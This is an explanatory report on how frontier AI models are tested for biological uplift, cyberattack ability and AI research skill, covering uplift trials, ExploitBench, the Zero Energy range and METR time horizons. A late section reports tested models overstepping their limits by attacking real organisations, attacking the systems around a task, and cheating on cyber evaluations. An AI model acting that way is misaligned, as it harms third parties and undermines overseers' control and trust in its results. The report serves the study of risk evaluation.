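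OpenAI has also not placed a model at its higher threshold, Critical. It classified Rosalind as High in October, after the model passed the warning scores on three of the four tests for that level, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High from those for Critical. As Mowshowitz reads the results, scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on those for Critical, while Sequitur found large improvements in its simulated laboratory.

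These results could all be accurate. A model might become much better at running experiments while gaining little new knowledge of virology and remaining poor at inventing threats. Even Mowshowitz, who suspects sandbagging, doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for a model that would deserve that rating, and is working out four representative scenarios to guide its threat models and safeguards.

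## Do biological test scores predict real help in a laboratory?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists who took the same troubleshooting test. But METR (2026) writes that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The most direct way to find out is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't.

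### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and AI models. The control group gets internet access because a real attacker would have it too. If people chose their own group, the most motivated or technical might all choose AI, and the model would seem to have caused their success. Random assignment spreads talent and experience roughly evenly, provided the groups are large enough.

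The organisers set a harmless task that requires techniques similar to those used to make a dangerous virus. They also publicly register in advance which result will count as the main one. A long experiment produces dozens of results, and a few will favour the AI group by luck. If the organisers picked their main result afterwards, they could easily pick one of those.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

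*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, with 153 participants compared with ten or fewer in earlier laboratory studies. Most were undergraduates from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The 77 people in the AI group could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had search engines, textbooks and videos.

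The work imitated reverse genetics, in which a scientist builds a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive in a dish, joining pieces of DNA into two specified rings (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants also practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette and measured an amount of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

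The main result was how many people completed all three core tasks. Converted from percentages into people, the results were:

| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
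| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group's lead in cell culture was significant, but this was one of several secondary comparisons. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

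### What nine successes can reveal

The main result is very uncertain because there were so few successes. With one more success in the AI group, the two groups would have had the same number. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

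Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. Only five people in the internet group succeeded, and the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes for the difference to be statistically significant. If the model had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have succeeded on average, so the trial would probably not have detected the effect. The team later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

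The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Only four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks. That would almost never happen if the true rate were 40%, or even the 27% that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. The result suggests a true rate between 2% and 13% for similar people with the same models and the same amount of time.

The team also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. The 1.42 figure is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the team chose this analysis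 after seeing how few people had finished. A modest benefit per task fits the data best, but it is still possible that there is no benefit.

### Trials on paper and on screen

In a planning trial, participants write out how they would obtain or make a weapon, and specialists grade the plans. These trials are cheaper and faster than laboratory work, and companies have relied on them more. The first ones found little benefit from AI. In 2024, a RAND study of 15 teams found no significant difference between those with AI and those with only the internet. The same year, OpenAI gave similar tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by less than one point out of ten, which was not statistically significant.

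In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, based partly on results from a planning trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that trial participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. It also lists a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people, which gave no evidence of uplift.

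A ratio of 2.53 would raise a plan's score from 20 points out of 100 to about 50. The higher-scoring plan isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work, since one serious mistake can ruin either. Opus 4 was also among the models available in the 2025 laboratory trial, where the AI group had no detectable advantage on the core tasks. The two results are compatible, since the trial's participants used several companies' models and the trial could have missed a moderate effect. But a company that had only the planning result might easily have expected far more success in the laboratory.

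Tests on a computer show a similar gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They estimated that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The absolute difference is less striking, at about 5% correct without AI and 17% with it, according to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*

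The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices therefore miss much of the help a model could give, even when the whole task is on a screen. They may leave out a detail the model needs, or reject a correct answer for a wrong one. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although a picture of the cells might have helped the model identify what was going wrong.

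In 2026, Anthropic reported a planning trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or the existing Kimi K3. The difference between the two models was not significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial of 20 people is too small to establish that. Comparing two models also can't show how much either one adds to an internet search.

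No published laboratory trial appears to have used 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some.

### Is hands-on skill the main barrier?

Some specialists think written tests greatly exaggerate the danger, because the difficult part of biology is physical. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory work to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing many times under supervision. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the hand, and students may need more than 50 attempts to learn it. A chatbot can describe these techniques but can't replace the practice. Participants in the 2025 trial seem to have noticed this, because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

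Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that a process with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall. She thinks AI helps substantially with only the first step, sourcing. If so, the overall chance stays very small. But by the same arithmetic, help with many steps would be dangerous. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at two of the seven steps, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%, and if it did so at all seven, to about 9%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many steps a model can improve.

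The trial's results count against a simple version of the hands-on argument. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher, even though it depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye. Most people in both groups failed at molecular cloning, which is partly done on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked more closely at the cloning failures for SecureBio and RAND. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments before they could assemble anything. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the bench work look like the obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. The laboratory notebooks gave a different picture:

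- 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials.
- 33 used the correct fragments in their last attempt.
- 29 also used the correct method of joining them.
- 12 produced both DNA rings.

The success rate in the lab work could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task, compared with 14 in the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, bad advice explains a good part of the failure, and better models can fix that advice.

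Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This supports the main objection to the trial, that it tested models people have since replaced. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, so the lag is hard to avoid. But nobody has yet shown that correct written advice on choosing fragments helps more novices complete the whole sequence.

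Critics also say that the participants had too little time. They could work for at most 156 hours and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, while a determined attacker might spend years. More time would probably raise the success rate in both groups, but it isn't obvious which would gain more. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project.

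The objection about who took part is stronger. An average over 77 students gives little information about unusually capable people. If one novice in a thousand could do something dangerous with a model's help, a group of 77 would have a 93% chance of including no such person. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people with a motive for a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources to carry one out. AI might matter most for the few who nearly have both, such as a biology graduate with a year of laboratory work. The trial excluded anyone with that much experience in its main techniques.

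### A trial that could settle it

The two sides disagree about what limits a novice who has good written advice. A trial could test this directly by adding a third group. The first group would have only the internet, and the second would also have the strongest current model. The third would send questions and photographs to an experienced virologist, who could reply only in writing.

The virologist's group would give a rough upper limit on what written advice can achieve. If its members mostly failed, manual skill would be the main barrier, and a better chatbot would not remove it. If they succeeded and the AI group did not, the problem would be the quality of the models' advice, which is improving. If both groups succeeded far more often than the internet group, the written tests would have been a valid warning. Repeating the comparison with people who have some laboratory experience would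 cover the attackers that the 2025 trial left out.

Such a trial would need many participants to detect a moderate effect. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, each group would need about 280 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. About 30 per group would be enough to detect a fivefold increase. Forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

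The models in a new trial would also be out of date by the time the results appeared. The results from the virologist's group would stay useful for longer, because they would indicate how much more a novice could do if the written advice were better.

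## How is a model's ability to attack computer systems measured?

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons. They can put the model on an isolated computer, let it attack another one, and have a program check whether the model got in. This test takes hours or days, while a laboratory trial of biological capabilities takes months.

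The main difficulty is that tests become too easy as models improve. Since 2024, testers have moved from short puzzles to known flaws in real software, then to simulated company networks and previously unknown flaws.

### Puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a designer hides a string of characters (the flag) behind a deliberate weakness in a program or website, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Human hackers compete to solve the same kind of puzzle. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code, and testers can run hundreds of them for little money.

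Scores rose quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. OpenAI's best score on its internal set of puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI has since retired the set as saturated.

Like Heron's exercises, the puzzles are better for ruling out a danger than for confirming one. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists what they lack, including realism, complexity and monitoring by defenders. The puzzles are also guaranteed to have a solution, whereas a hacker facing a real network doesn't know whether there is a way in, or which of a thousand machines to try first.

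### Known flaws in real software

The next kind of test uses real software with a flaw that someone has already found and fixed. The model has to turn a description of the flaw into an exploit, which is a working attack. This ability is dangerous because many organisations install fixes late, so attackers can still use the flaw against them.

*ExploitBench* (2026) contains 41 such flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It divides each attack into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. A model gets 50% for a flaw if it demonstrates eight stages and full credit if it reaches the last one, so the score shows how far an unsuccessful attack got. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for each flaw.

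In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model that had reached the last stage, and it did so on just one of the 41 flaws. An unreleased model reached it on 18. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The score combines five attempts at each flaw, so some attempts may have failed.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 100% as a headline result, but the company's system card cautions that contamination may have inflated the score. In response, OpenAI built a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored only 39%, according to noze's commentary on the release, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra probably scored lower partly because it had not memorized these flaws, though they may also be harder. OpenAI will need to keep replacing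 the set, because later models will train on data from the summer of 2026.

While working on the new set, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. This was stronger evidence than the score, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure what the model could do with flaws it was given.

Top scores on other tests of this kind are also close to the maximum. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. It has 262 challenges based on 19 privately developed programs. In the system card that introduced the benchmark, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

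### Simulated networks

Attackers usually have to do more than break one program to get what they want. To steal a company's research, they may have to move between machines, collect passwords and keep track of what they learn from one day to the next. Testers measure how well a model can do this by using a cyber range, a simulated network of several computers.

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack on it that takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. The model gets standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

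In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. However, the newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This makes a real improvement more likely.

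In a long attack, small gains in reliability at each step also produce large gains in overall success. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got each one right 96.3% of the time would complete the attack in 30% of its attempts. Raising that reliability to 98.4% would double the share to 60%. A model can therefore seem to become able to complete a whole attack suddenly, even though its skill at each step has barely changed. Tracking the average number of steps completed gives earlier warning.

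The ranges were easier than most real targets. They were small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to the network. AISI also pointed out that the ranges did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### The cyber time horizon

Puzzle scores are hard to compare over several years because testers keep replacing the puzzles. AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take.

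AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tests models on short hacking tasks and assigns each task the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It then uses each model's success rates to estimate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the time an expert would need, and the model may take much more or less.

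AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period to see how fast the horizon grows. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. If the best models could handle 16-minute tasks, a year later they would handle 45-minute tasks at the slower rate and about 94-minute tasks at the faster one.

Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other measurements are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019.

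Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. They also reached the limit of the method, which can estimate a horizon only if some tasks are long enough for the model to start failing. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

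AISI can estimate a horizon for these models only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, they succeed too often for it to calculate one. The fixed limit makes models from different years comparable, but the resulting estimates understate what an attacker who used more tokens could do. A model can also lengthen its horizon by using fewer tokens for the same work, so some of the measured growth may come from greater efficiency, which would also help an attacker.

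### Unknown flaws in hardened software

In the hardest tests, a model tries to break into current software without being told whether it has a flaw or where. The software is often hardened, meaning its makers have added protections that limit what an attacker can do with a flaw. Contamination is much less of a problem here, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about.

OpenAI's experts ran several trials like this with Astra in a closed laboratory, including one on a web browser and one on an operating system. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours and was on a version that lacked some of the protections in the public release. The experts then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The complete attack could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a malicious file. On the operating system,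 Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

OpenAI also created 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to contain its own models. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the challenges and Sol on one.

The security company Irregular ran a larger outside test, which it describes in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, which Irregular grouped by how hard it expected them to be:

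| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Human experts evidently aren't very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model. This is a problem for any threshold that relies on words such as "hardened", because a target that is hard for people to attack may be easier for a model.

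Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### Does the evidence meet OpenAI's definition of Critical?

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI said that it had. It cited the perfect ExploitBench score, the 20 newer flaws, the two zero-days and the experts' trials. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions, so the table compares the evidence published by early September with each part of both:

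| Part of the definition | Evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition 1:** finds zero-days and develops working exploits | Successes on a browser, an operating system and V8, plus several in Irregular's tests | Clear |
| Of all severity levels | Full control of an operating system at one end, and unauthorised changes to text messages on a phone at the other | Probable, but without a count by severity |
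| In many hardened, critical systems | Two named kinds of hardened target at OpenAI, and no fully hardened target at Irregular | Weak |
| Without human intervention | Experts supervised but gave no ideas, apart from asking Astra to adapt its browser attack | Good |
| **Condition 2:** plans and carries out new attack strategies from start to finish | A complete browser attack, and 9 of Irregular's 10 long scenarios solved at least once | Partial, with little evidence about novelty |
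| Against hardened targets | The browser and the operating system | Good |
| Given only a high-level goal | The experts' opening prompt stated the goal, and Astra also got the source code and common research tools | Good |

The word "many" is the weakest part of the case. OpenAI says that Astra's targets included a browser and an operating system, but it doesn't say how many others Astra attacked or how often it failed. Two successes would be much more impressive in two attempts than in twenty. The word "critical" is also open to interpretation. Hospitals and power companies run browsers and operating systems, but breaking into one of their office computers doesn't by itself give an attacker control of a ventilator or a turbine.

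Irregular's negative result seems to conflict with OpenAI's successes. The two organizations may have meant different things by "hardened", and outsiders can't compare the targets because OpenAI withheld the product names to protect users. OpenAI may also have given Astra more computing power per target. OpenAI ran the model at its highest effort with up to 64 copies working together, while Irregular had to cover 226 challenges.

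On a strict reading, the published evidence did not show that Astra fully met either condition. Calling it Critical was still reasonable, because test results are a lower bound on a model's ability and OpenAI presumably has evidence it can't publish. It would also have been odd to put a model that could independently break into an up-to-date browser at the same level as Sol.

### A hardened network

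Stronger evidence for the second condition came three months later, on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a new range with much better security than The Last Ones. AISI had not planted a route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route.

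Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for its offices, management and laboratories. The model starts without any passwords and has to gain administrative control of the research network. AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to complete it.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. Sol failed all of its runs. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78% at 95% confidence, so a few lucky runs can't explain this result, though they could explain the earlier results on The Last Ones.

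Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The models were instructed only to reach the goal, so their behaviour fits well with OpenAI's second condition, which requires a new strategy carried out from start to finish against a hardened target. The remaining doubt is whether a simulated network counts as a hardened target.

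The test setup also weakens the result. A misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep off limits at the start. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security fixes. The next version will correct the router and test the models from both outside and inside the network. Until then, Zero Energy is better evidence of what a model can do once it has been given access than of whether it can break in by itself.

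### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy ran automated security software, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks or responding to them. A security team could have disconnected a compromised machine and made the model start again. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

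**Stealth.** Most ranges don't limit how much detectable activity a model generates. Irregular tests evasion separately, and GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate there was 52%, against 51% for Sol, although Astra improved on almost everything else. If this holds generally, detection is one of the better defences against these models, but only for a company that reacts quickly. Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that reads its alerts the next morning could easily be too late.

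The cost of a run affects how many attacks a criminal group can attempt, though OpenAI's thresholds don't mention it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 at public prices, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also used 73.1 million tokens, almost 30 times the limit that AISI sets when it estimates time horizons, so a test with a small token budget could have missed the ability.

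Those prices don't include getting a model without cyber safeguards, which is the hardest part. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, and criminals can't buy that version from OpenAI. They would have to get around the safeguards, steal the weights or wait for a comparable open-weight model, which anybody can download. AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

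**Human help.** These tests measure what a model does alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a person, and a skilled hacker could steer a model away from dead ends. OpenAI's High threshold is about scaling up attacks, and there a small group directing many copies of a model may be a more realistic threat than a model acting alone. An uplift trial like those in biology would measure how much a model helps by having hackers of different skill levels attack the same range with and without it.

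A company can also use this ability defensively, to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, seven teams built AI systems that found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at about $152 per fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports the results. In OpenAI's trials, Astra wrote reports on the flaws it found and proposed fixes, and OpenAI sent the findings to the software's maintainers.

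None of the attack tests measures these benefits, so a high score isn't enough to tell whether a model makes the world's computers less secure overall. That depends heavily on how quickly organisations fix their systems. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a fix protects only those who install it, and some old systems can't be fixed at all. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix exposed systems within hours instead of days. Restricting a model also has drawbacks, and OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

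### When models under test reached real systems

In 2026, several models went beyond their tests and acted against real organisations. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws. Their usual safeguards were off, as is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability, so the version being tested is often the most dangerous one.

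In an AISI evaluation that began on 25 July, agents had to attack three connected simulated networks, and their instructions named several systems as off limits. AISI gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Some of them took sustained action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the limits, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's model.

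AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor runs as they happen and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused evaluations, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. OpenAI moved its own tests into more isolated environments, switched to a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run, and promised to recommend security controls to outside testers.

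Testing a model offline is safer but less realistic. Human hackers look things up, and so did Astra in OpenAI's browser and operating-system trials, where it had web access. An offline score is therefore more likely to understate what a model could do. For most tests, the added safety is worth the loss of realism, since testers can supply manuals and software in advance.

Testers also can't rely on a model to stay within the limits set for it. OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

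The same behaviour can spoil the measurement. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a fault in the test gets credit for an attack it never made. OpenAI now uses a second model to check that each ExploitGym success used the intended flaw. On Zero Energy, where there was no intended route, AISI had to study what the models did to determine how the misconfigured router had helped them.

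## How are models tested on AI research tasks?

The thresholds for self-improvement compare a model with the staff of an AI company. OpenAI's High threshold is the level of a strong mid-career engineer, while Anthropic's threshold covers all of its research scientists and engineers. Testers can't give a model a whole company's work, so they give it parts of the job, such as speeding up training code or repeating a published experiment. A program can score many of these tasks, as it can with hacking tasks. Other parts of research, such as choosing which question to pursue, need human judges and much more time.

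### Problems with a fixed score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list the best-known tests that a program can score, including these four:

- In MLE-Bench, a model enters 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Testers compare its entries with those of the human competitors.
- RE-Bench has seven problems in machine-learning engineering and compares models with human experts working under time limits.
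- CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published study and checks whether it can reproduce the results.
- In PostTrainBench, a model has a fixed time to train a small language model further so that it does better on question-answering tests.

Some of these tests are saturated or nearly so, meaning that models score close to the maximum. On CORE-Bench, models reproduced about 20% of results in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR takes some of the tasks for its time horizons from RE-Bench, and METR (2026) described the full set as nearly saturated early in the year. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that beat human experts at optimising the training of a language model about the size of GPT-2.

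Anthropic runs its own test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times the code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

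This doesn't mean Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a skilled researcher. Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a week, and it cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains a company's largest models. The comparison between models is more reliable, because every model had the same task.

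Anthropic has also tested Claude on a longer project about whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

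The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents that are given a score can try many ideas and keep whatever raises it, which may favour methods that suit the test better than the underlying problem.

### How METR's time horizon works

METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025. Like AISI's horizon for hacking, it measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs. METR's original tasks ranged from steps that take a developer one second to research problems that experts work on for eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

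1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives unusually slow people less weight than an ordinary average. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
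3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.
4. METR finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

On the curve, the model's odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance of success, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%.

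On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Shortening the task by a factor of 10.7 therefore raised the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which makes *k* about 0.58. With that value, the odds fall by a third each time the task doubles in length:

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
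| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

A model with a horizon of nearly five hours would therefore still fail about one in five half-hour tasks. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them accurately.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on whether its failures are caught. If a program can pick out the best of several attempts, a 50% success rate may be enough. But on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so more attempts would help only with the remaining third. If nobody checks the work, even an 80% success rate is low for a long project.

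The human completion times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer in the first week of a job. METR thinks an employee who already knew the project would be faster, so the time horizon probably overstates a model's ability relative to a company's own researchers.

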